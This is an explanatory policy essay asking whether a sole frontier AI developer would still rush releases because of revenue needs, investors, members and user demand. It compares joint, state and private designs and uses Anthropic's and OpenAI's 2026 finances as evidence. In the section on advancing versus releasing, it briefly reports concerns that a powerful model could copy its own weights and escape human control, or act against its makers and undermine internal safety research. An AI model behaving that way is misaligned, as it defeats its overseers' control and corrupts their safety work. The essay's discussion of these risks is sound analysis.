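# Would a single AI developer still face commercial pressure to move fast?

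## What a single AI developer is and where pressure to release comes from

A single AI developer is an organisation that alone has the permission or the means to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of its time. No such organisation exists at the end of 2026. Several writers on AI policy have proposed one, usually a project that a group of governments would sponsor and oversee, partly because competing companies hurry. Such a project would have no competitors. It might finish training a model that customers would pay for immediately, while its testers wanted six months to look for dangerous behaviour. If only fear of competitors makes developers hurry, the directors would wait. But they might release the model sooner if the project had to sell it to pay its electricity bill, or if the governments that financed it wanted their money back.

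Product pressure is pressure to advance or release capabilities sooner than a judgement about safety alone would advise. If testers ask for six months and the directors allow only three because they are short of money, product pressure caused the cut. Rivalry pressure is the part of product pressure that comes from fear that a competitor will advance or release first. An early release doesn't prove either kind of pressure, since the model may have passed its tests early. Product pressure is hard to measure because outsiders usually see the release date but seldom the date the testers wanted. Military rivalry, national prestige and scientists' ambition can also hurry a project, but they are separate causes, and the question here is about commercial and public demand.

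### The forms a single developer could take

Governments could pay for a joint project out of their budgets, as European states pay for the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Such member contributions do not depend on sales. Governments could instead buy shares in the project and expect the shares to pay. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) follows the shareholding design: member countries would invest for equity returns, vote in proportion to their shares and ban frontier training anywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.)

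One government could also act alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a case where the United States takes direct control of AGI development, with a board that has legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. She points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might use it to take so much of the computing supply that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether this is feasible. A state project could be funded from an annual budget or, as a state enterprise, charge for what it makes. The remaining form is a dominant private company, which might outcompete its rivals or hold the only licence. It would still have shareholders and charge for its products. These forms can be combined. Forethought's joint project would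 contract the development work out to one or more companies, so a board of governments could oversee a for-profit firm.

### Four sources of product pressure

Proposals for a single AI developer aim to remove the pressure that comes from rivals. A company that releases late may lose customers for good, and one that trains late may never catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example from the prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An S-1 is the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads the company as willing to slow down only if the whole industry does.

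A developer with no rivals can still be under commercial pressure if it must sell products to pay for its work. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". The advertisements changed what OpenAI sold, but nothing in the episode shows that they made any model ship sooner. A developer that is short of money can therefore respond in ways other than releasing models faster.

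Much of the pressure to release depends on whether the developer has secure revenue, meaning income that continues whether or not a new product ships soon. Examples are a multi-year grant, or fees from customers who will keep paying for last year's model because nobody sells a better one. Competition makes such customers scarce. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, and suggests that price cuts by competitors may be the reason. A company without rivals would have had less reason to give up that money. It could also earn monopoly rent, the profit above a competitive return that a firm earns because it has no effective rivals. That profit could pay for a long period of testing, but it could also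 make delay more expensive if the new model would earn much more than the old one.

Owners and members may want a return even when the bills are paid. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. That was about twice the $70 billion of computing and infrastructure spending due within twelve months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic could therefore survive a slow year, but its shareholders might object to one. Member governments in a joint project could object too, since they might expect profits, contracts for their own industries, services, or early access to the models.

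Company law can partly relieve pressure from shareholders. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements give directors room to choose longer testing over earlier sales, but the duty to balance does not specify how many months of delayed sales a given risk justifies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) includes the possibility that some investors will discount the stock because of the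 company's public benefit status.

Even a project with no owners and no bills to pay could face pressure from users and citizens who want the benefits. If a model still in testing suggested a treatment for a fatal disease, patients and their elected representatives would ask why patients had to wait. Forethought's draft treaty promises AI that helps people live longer and happier lives, and taxpayers who had financed a project on that promise could fairly ask when they would get that AI.

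A monopoly on frontier development removes rivals in every form of single developer. What remains differs from form to form:

| Form | Need for revenue | Who expects a return | Who wants the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project paid for by contributions | None while governments keep paying | Members, in access and contracts | Citizens whose taxes pay for it |
| Joint project with shareholding members | Likely once the first investment runs out | Members, in dividends as well as access | Citizens of member states, and other countries with a promise of access |
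| State enterprise | Depends on whether the treasury covers losses | The treasury | Voters |
| Dominant private company | Yes, though monopoly rent may meet it easily | Shareholders | Customers, and citizens through their governments |

### Advancing capabilities and releasing them

A developer advances capabilities when it trains a stronger model, and releases them when it lets outsiders use a model. It can train new models without releasing any, or train nothing for a year while selling an old model to more people. Release also comes in degrees. A developer can let a few firms query a model on its own servers, open that service to everyone, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), which it cannot later take back.

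The distinction matters because a good deal of the danger can arise before any release. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that thieves could steal the weights of a model that only the developer's staff use, that the staff could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its weights off the developer's hardware and escape human control before its training was complete. Anthropic describes a related worry to investors in a passage that Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a model that acted against its makers' intentions inside the company could undermine that work.

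A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added a warning that it may "imminently" reach the point at which, by its own safety policy's definition, AI has dramatically accelerated progress. A developer in that position keeps progressing when it doesn't release its best model. It may even move faster, because it is using that model to develop the next one.

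The four sources of pressure affect release and advance unequally. Users get nothing from an unreleased model, so their demand is mostly pressure to release. The need for revenue is also pressure to release, and it pushes a developer to advance only to the extent that buyers want something better than they already have. Rivals speed up both, and the plan that Mowshowitz finds in Anthropic's prospectus is about advance. A single developer could also be slower at one and faster at the other. Forethought would have its project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gains a lead long enough to stop at dangerous moments, even though AGI would arrive earlier as a result. Evidence that a monopolist sells its products late is therefore weak evidence about how fast it builds them.

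### The frontier market at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field, and none has a secure lead over the others. Mowshowitz describes the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipping relative to competitors' in the third quarter of 2026. Google can draw on a much older and larger business, while Anthropic and OpenAI rely on AI sales and outside capital. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*; Landymore gives the loss that OpenAI reported to investors as $10.9 billion. Dina also reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and to triple its revenue to about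 $105 billion in 2027. But its annual sales pace had not changed in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic has found it easier to raise capital than OpenAI has. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), while OpenAI was still trying in early December to close a funding round of $20 billion. Both need a great deal of capital. Anthropic alone has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

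### What is in dispute

Anthropic and OpenAI have rivals, bills, investors and impatient users all at once, so their conduct cannot show which of these makes them hurry, or how they would behave without rivals. People who favour a single developer and people who doubt the idea are both guessing, because nobody has observed an AI industry with only one developer, and they disagree on five points.

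A developer without rivals may still choose not to delay a release for testing. Six months of testing would not lose it any customers to a competitor, but it would lose six months of sales. The developer may also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety, such as contentment with a product that already sells well, in which case it may not spend the extra time on testing.

Another disagreement is over how much a sole developer would depend on new revenue. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 implies burning almost $4 billion in cash a month on average. Each month of delay would strain a sole developer with costs on that scale and no other funding, but might do little harm if its existing models brought in secure revenue. It is also unclear how patient member governments would be. They can borrow cheaply and wait decades for a return, which ought to make them patient shareholders. But they also face elections,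 and each may want visible contracts or services for its own country before the project is ready.

If sales and shares bring the pressure back, government contributions could in principle replace both. But Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends hold, and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project. The last disagreement would remain even if governments paid for the whole project. It would have no competitors, no product to sell and no shareholders, but millions of people would still want to use its model. It is uncertain whether that demand alone would be enough to shorten testing, and the answer may depend on how much the public knows about what the model can do.

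## The view that ending rivalry removes most of the pressure

Suppose a company has finished a model and its testers want three more months. In an ordinary market, a competitor that released first would take some customers, and the company could win many of them back later. In a winner-take-all market, where the first or best seller captures most of the value, the company could lose nearly everything by waiting. Even a small chance of that matters. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, a 2% chance of losing it would be an expected loss of $20 billion, more than Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. A developer with no rivals would still collect the prize, three months late. People who think that most product pressure comes from the fear of losing to a rival therefore expect a monopoly to remove most of it.

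Leaders of AI companies often blame their speed on rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety commitment, which was never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". His argument is that one company's pause doesn't improve safety if the others build the dangerous model anyway, which is a separate concern from losing customers. The argument wouldn't apply to a sole developer, because its pause would stop all frontier development.

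Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a related point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He was sure researchers could solve the technical risks if they had time and worked together, but thought this would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other. Both men have an interest in this explanation, since it excuses their companies. Fortune also describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to go public that year, so Anthropic may not have been thinking only of competitors.

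### Early proposals for an exclusive project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international institution should have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and cloud companies would block larger training runs. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then slowly expand them. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

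They argue that competing companies can't work like this because safety has a cost, which they call a "safety tax". Connecting a model to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more dangerous but also more attractive to buyers, so a careful company loses business to a careless one. With only one legal developer, buyers have no careless company to turn to. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil likewise present MAGIC as an alternative to "a race between corporations".

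Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss the politics of such a ban. They expect member states to support the consortium and share its benefits, first scientific breakthroughs such as a cure for cancer and later profits from automating much of the economy. They treat these benefits as a reason to join, but do not consider whether states that joined for a cancer cure would tolerate a long wait for it.

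### Forethought's short-term monopoly

The research group Forethought gives the most detailed recent version of the idea in a January 2026 note. It wants at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, to give the developer "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, when AI does AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. It thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also speed up uses of AI that are worth less commercially or militarily and ban particularly dangerous ones, which a company with rivals could rarely do.

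The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding countries would invest in it and own most of the equity, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight sharing 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Only shares held by countries would carry votes.

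The United States could therefore decide most matters alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that limiting the other countries' influence to a few decisions should make the plan more feasible and prevent bureaucracy from slowing it down. Those decisions include deploying a model, publishing its weights, and giving a private company the right to commercialise the work. Each would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could block a release by itself, and so could any four of the other founders together. If the members cannot agree, the model stays inside the project, so the rule favours caution.

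It does less to slow the training of new models. Adopting a policy that ties further development to safety measures would take two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could set the pace, because it would hold a simple majority. The project's much larger training runs are also meant to give it a lead. It wouldn't need a lead if it had no rivals, so Forethought evidently expects someone outside the project to keep trying to compete.

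The same countries would have a financial interest in what they voted on, since they would share the profits. The project would also sell the 23% in stages to help pay for successive training runs. Forethought offers this as a best guess and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

### Doubts about a single Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude more cautiously that merging the Western developers into one would reduce racing among them, though perhaps only modestly. Teams inside a single project could race each other. Governments could also slow the race between separate companies through regulation, which would leave less racing for a monopoly to remove.

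Competition can also make companies safer. Companies with rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. They may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A monopoly would weaken all these incentives. A single Western project might also prompt China to speed up, in which case the project would still have a rival.

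Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested at the World Economic Forum that rivalry between companies might end without a monopoly. He said he could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he argued, that would leave competition between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". If he is right, two companies could agree to wait and both stay in business. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, filed that October, as still making a slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

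Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. But they largely agree with its supporters about commercial pressure. They write that competition gives companies a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and that a single project would not naturally have this incentive. They count this as a harm because the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, though someone who wants longer testing could count it as a benefit. The prediction is theoretical, and it holds only if nothing else, such as a need for money, gives the project a reason to sell.

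One of their remedies for poor access is to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would bring back some of the rivalry. Those companies could not train a frontier model themselves, but each would want the next model as soon as possible and could lobby the project for it.

### Has anyone got too far ahead to catch?

Anthropic once raised money on something close to the winner-take-all expectation. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reports that the company was seeking $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more powerful than any then available. In the same pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Investors pay more for a lead they believe will last, so the company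 had a motive to exaggerate.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Hausenloy and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The owner of such systems could sell a substitute for most paid labour. That is an enormous prize, but one company would not necessarily get all of it. Anthropic's prediction was about more than one company, so it would fit a market that a few leaders share and nobody else can enter.

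No single company has taken a clear lead with the models of 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to the group's *Our latest work*. The companies' order has also changed. At Davos, the moderator recalled that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI a year earlier, and Hassabis replied that its research had brought it back towards the top.

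Revenue doesn't look winner-take-all either. OpenAI took in more than half as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, and a runner-up in a winner-take-all market would earn far less than that. Both companies made losses, however, so the market may not be able to support both once investors stop paying. Hadshar and Davidson's rough test is whether total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, in which case two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. The 2026 losses don't settle the question, because both companies are spending heavily on models and computing that have yet to earn anything.

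Falling prices suggest that an early lead soon loses its value. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The rate of decline depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold a year at some levels of performance.

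Some of this comes from the leading developers themselves. The cheaper model in that example, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also OpenAI's. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes the figures as good news for the leaders. Their models are getting smarter, and also cheaper at every level of performance, so he thinks open models threaten them less than it appears. The price data show that any given level of capability is soon worth little, but not which companies will sell the more capable models that follow.

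Measurements of how far other developers trail the leader are better evidence, and they put the gap at months. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of a few months can still be worth a great deal of money. Amodei said at Davos that revenue rises steeply with a model's ability, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2025. So far, though, being first has brought only a temporary advantage over competitors.

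### AI that speeds up AI research

Supporters of the winner-take-all view can reply that the market has not tipped yet because, until recently, people did most of the research, and people in different companies work at similar speeds. They can argue that a company could pull ahead if its models can do the research themselves.

Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of its nearest follower when the leader's models start making its research five times faster. The follower needs seven months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 35 months of progress at the old rate, so its lead grows from seven months of work to 35. The follower then speeds up too and is still only seven months behind in calendar time, but the difference between the two products is much larger, and it keeps growing if each new model speeds up research further.

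Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why winning matters so much to people who want to race. If AI advances feed back into AI research, the first to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such dominance. They point out that without it, the losers may catch up in time, and losing is much less frightening. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* allows for both outcomes. Competitors might soon catch up with the first project to build AGI, or a large enough intelligence explosion might turn that project into a de facto world government.

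Several things could keep the feedback weak. Amodei said at Davos that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and named chip manufacturing and model training time. Hassabis said it was unknown whether the loop could fully close, and expected it to close more slowly wherever researchers have to check results by physical experiment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. In my example, such limits might cut the speed-up from fivefold to twofold, and the leader would then gain only 14 months of progress while the follower caught up to the threshold.

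The close race of 2025 and 2026 cannot refute the tipping argument, since it mostly took place before the feedback could have had much effect. Anthropic has warned investors that AI may very soon dramatically accelerate its progress. If that happens and the followers' models are still only a few months behind the leader's in capability, the argument will look much weaker.

### If being first is worth less

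If the winner-take-all expectation is false, companies still compete, but for a smaller prize. A company that spends three more months on testing loses some sales and customers, but it can win many of those customers back with its next model. It might even come out ahead if the rival's hurried release goes badly. Regulators would also have an easier task, because a company that broke an agreement to wait would gain only a few months' advantage.

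Companies would still face pressure from rivals if the market were not winner-take-all. Epoch AI points out that when leads are short, a company can't rely on a fixed level of capability and has to keep building better models or offer better services. Each release would matter less, but there would always be another one to hurry. A monopoly would end this pressure, but that would be less of a relief than supporters of the view claim, and the need to pay bills and satisfy shareholders would account for more of companies' current haste.

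Managers' beliefs about the market also matter. A company that expects the market to tip towards one winner will hurry to be that winner, and its rivals will hurry in response. As long as the leading companies expect this, having a single developer would remove a real pressure, even if the market would never tip.

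## The view that revenue, investors and members bring the pressure back

Companies that blame rivals for their haste also have bills and investors, which a monopoly would not remove. Some people think these financial pressures matter at least as much as competition. They argue that frontier AI needs very large and rising sums, which come from customers, investors and lenders who expect growth or repayment by a certain date. In their view, managers then favour whatever they can sell by that date, even if the testers want longer. Each part of this argument could hold for a developer with no competitors.

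### How financing could hurry a release

Suppose that at the start of April a sole developer has $4 billion in the bank and owes $6 billion for computing at the end of June. It has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month, and its testers want three months to test it. If the directors agree, the developer will be $2 billion short. If they cut testing to one month to meet the payment date, two months of sales will cover the gap. The directors could instead borrow the $2 billion, sell shares or ask the supplier to wait, so the argument is strongest when those options are expensive or unavailable.

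Anthropic has obligations of this kind on a much larger scale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay much of that no matter how little its customers use. Its customers have promised far less. About 80% of revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Companies tend to list many risks in a prospectus because omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, but Anthropic's cloud contracts do require these payments.

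Shareholders have looser deadlines, since they can't demand their money back. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will pay no dividends, so its shareholders gain only if the share price rises, which usually requires sales growth. A listed company reports its sales every quarter, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this leaves little room for safety work that might take months or years. Anthropic listed only in November 2026, so it's too early to tell from its releases whether that is true. But investors may already have affected how the company presents itself. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal business in its prospectus by playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety.

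There is less evidence for the last step, that investors' expectations would lead a developer to shorten its testing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that would leave that decision to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If managers decide, the trustees who choose most of the directors may never hear that the testers disagreed.

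### What would survive a monopoly

If governments merged the American developers into one project, existing debt would remain unchanged. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That entity has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. Unless taxpayers made the payments, the merged project would inherit the chips and have to earn money from them.

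Some suppliers are also investors, an arrangement that the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) calls circular financing. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and, according to capefearadvisors, put $8 billion into its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth through larger computing bills and a more valuable stake, and it would do so even if Anthropic had no competitors.

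Staff who hold shares lose money when a delay lowers the share price, and they have some power over directors. OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back four days after the board dismissed him in November 2023, although an independent review found that the board had dismissed him over a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of its board. A monopoly would have less need to attract researchers with shares, because they couldn't leave for another frontier developer. It could pay them in cash instead, which would weaken this pressure.

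Customers with no other supplier can still buy less, so a sole developer that sells on promises of better models has deadlines to meet. For example, a law firm might sign a three-year contract because the developer has promised a better model each year. If no better model arrives, the firm may not renew, and may go back to doing the work with people or older software.

Member governments with shares would want growth for the same reason as other shareholders. Each of Forethought's staged share sales would work much like a company's funding round, with buyers looking at what the last model had earned before deciding what to pay for the next block of shares. If the project had held back a finished model for a year, it could show them test results but no sales from that model.

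A monopoly developer would also bear only part of the damage from an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, separate from competition, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, hard to trace, or borne by people outside the company. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales and prevent $3 billion of expected damage, of which the developer would have to pay $500 million. Waiting would leave society $2 billion better off and the developer $500 million worse off, whether or not it had rivals.

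### Do different legal structures resist the pressure?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compared three developers' legal structures with their conduct to see whether a company's legal form changes what it does. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a capped-profit company that limited investors' returns and was controlled by a nonprofit, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. If legal form mattered a great deal, the three should behave differently, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed with its form.

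According to Lévesque, all three hold that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, yet in the end they resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the rising cost of training and running models, which forces companies to keep raising money. OpenAI has moved furthest in this direction. Its founders chose nonprofit status to take the profit motive out of AI development, according to University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). It later dropped a commitment to being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* reports. Lévesque's announcement of the study, *Coming Soon* (2026), predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, though they also give activist shareholders new ways to hold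 companies to their commitments.

All three companies have rivals, so the study can't show how much pressure revenue would cause without them. If a careful company is short of money because it loses customers to a careless one, a monopoly would remove that shortage. Alphabet's case is hard to explain by the need to cover costs alone, because it could live off its older business, yet Lévesque groups it with the other two. The reason could be its shareholders' expectations or fear that chatbots will take customers from its search engine. Companies can also favour finances without shortening testing, as with OpenAI's advertisements.

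### The case for a project that sells nothing

If no legal structure can keep out financial pressure, a single developer could avoid it by having nothing to sell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) supports part of this reasoning by arguing that hybrids, which put profit incentives under nonprofit oversight, are structurally incoherent. A noncommercial project would remove the profit incentives.

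Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after a laboratory that is funded by member contributions and publishes its results instead of selling them. An AI project on that model would lose no income by waiting six months. Advocates of public AI start from a different concern, the concentration of power. *Public AI* (2024), which describes AI as "infrastructure for the common good", names the high cost of AI development as one cause of that concentration. A publicly funded developer would address this concern, and it could also address the one about haste if it did not depend on sales.

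A public body or a consortium can still earn revenue. Many public railways and water suppliers charge for their services, and the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would eventually distribute profits from automation. The financing argument therefore holds only if the project may not sell products and governments commit the money years in advance. If a legislature votes on the budget every year, it can ask each time what the money has produced, and the project would have a deadline again. Banning sales also makes this arrangement the most expensive for governments, because no customers share the bill.

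### Whether old products could pay the bills

A developer can need revenue without needing a new product soon. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, used its telephone earnings to fund long-term research at Bell Labs for decades. An AI monopolist might do the same with earnings from the models it already sells. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, almost seven times the cost of serving its customers. A sole developer with those figures would have nearly $14 billion left for staff, research and everything else while it tested its next model, and no rival would force its prices down.

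Anthropic could survive a slow year even with its present commitments. Four quarters of sales at the level of the third quarter of 2026 would almost cover the computing and infrastructure spending due within twelve months, and savings could cover the rest. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company also raised $26 billion in a private placement alongside its listing. Bills alone would not force a company in this position to cut a six-month test short. Several years without growth would be harder, because it has committed to much more spending beyond those twelve months.

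Revenue can even be a reason to test for longer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI provider sells access to firms that bear costs when its AI is unsafe. These firms will pay more for safer AI, so the provider profits from making it safer. Competition among these firms generally increases the provider's investment in safety, and that competition would continue even with a single AI developer. But the firms pay extra only to avoid costs that would fall on them, so this incentive does little to protect outsiders, whose risk of harm is a concern raised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

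Once its rivals have gone, a monopolist can raise prices until any further increase would reduce its profit. If it already charges that much, it can't make up for a delayed product by raising prices again.

The monopolist's old models may also lose value. Bans on frontier training would still let other companies sell existing models and improve small ones. A monopoly would probably slow the rapid fall in prices that Epoch AI measured in a competitive market, but last year's frontier model would still have to compete with other companies' cheaper models. The sooner those became good enough for most customers, the sooner the monopolist would need something new to sell.

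How much a single developer would hurry therefore depends on how secure its revenue is. Lenders and suppliers need only their scheduled payments, so steady income from old products would satisfy them. Shareholders who bought in expectation of growth would want more, but they may have little power to demand it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Other shareholders can sell, but a lower share price would hurt Anthropic mainly if it needed to sell new shares or pay its staff in shares. A company with secure revenue would seldom need to sell new shares.

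Anthropic doesn't have such revenue yet. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, about 2% of its cloud commitments. It has begun offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. A sole developer could ask for the same commitment without the discount, because its customers would have nowhere else to buy a frontier model.

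## The view that a single developer should earn its money and accept some pressure

A ban on sales would free a single developer from customers and shareholders, but governments would have to fund it entirely. A third view is that the developer should sell its products and accept the resulting pressure, while a regulator stops any release that is too dangerous. The fullest design of this kind is *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s. He proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments around the world can buy their shares, and that the host country regulates them.

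He assumes that profit will significantly influence what such a company sells, to whom and at what price. He accepts commercial pressure as part of an arrangement that companies and governments might actually adopt, but doesn't praise it for its own sake. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. In a later version of the paper, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, he writes that he is not strongly convinced of the proposal and wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

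### How the single company would work

Bostrom calls the single company AGI Corp and, in his main example, places it in the United States. It would be listed on a stock exchange, and foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Private investors in AGI Corp could vote as well as governments, whereas in Forethought's project only countries' shares would carry votes.

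Some shares would carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives an example with three classes, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share and the same right to profits. Suppose investors held 900 million shares of the lowest class and a small group held 1 million of the highest. The group would receive about 0.1% of the profits but cast 53% of the votes. If its members owned nothing else in the company, they could delay a release and lose almost no money themselves. But Bostrom suggests giving some of these shares to founders, who usually have a large financial stake as well.

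The American government could help AGI Corp get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting competitors' access to chips, or letting it buy those competitors. The government could also license only one company. It would keep the power to block unsafe products and to halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

In return, the government would promise not to expropriate the company, whether by nationalising it, imposing special punitive taxes or forcing foreign shareholders to sell. The company could make a seizure harder by putting data centres in several countries. Bostrom also suggests data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. A large majority of those countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding the messages if the US government broke its promise.

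### What investors would bring

Private investors could supply money that legislatures may refuse. Bostrom expects a project modelled on CERN or the Manhattan Project to need massive government funding, whereas AGI Corp could draw on private savings and on public money already in pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. He thinks official backing might also lower its cost of capital. Cheaper capital would make it easier for the company to go a few months without a new product, which could reduce the pressure to release.

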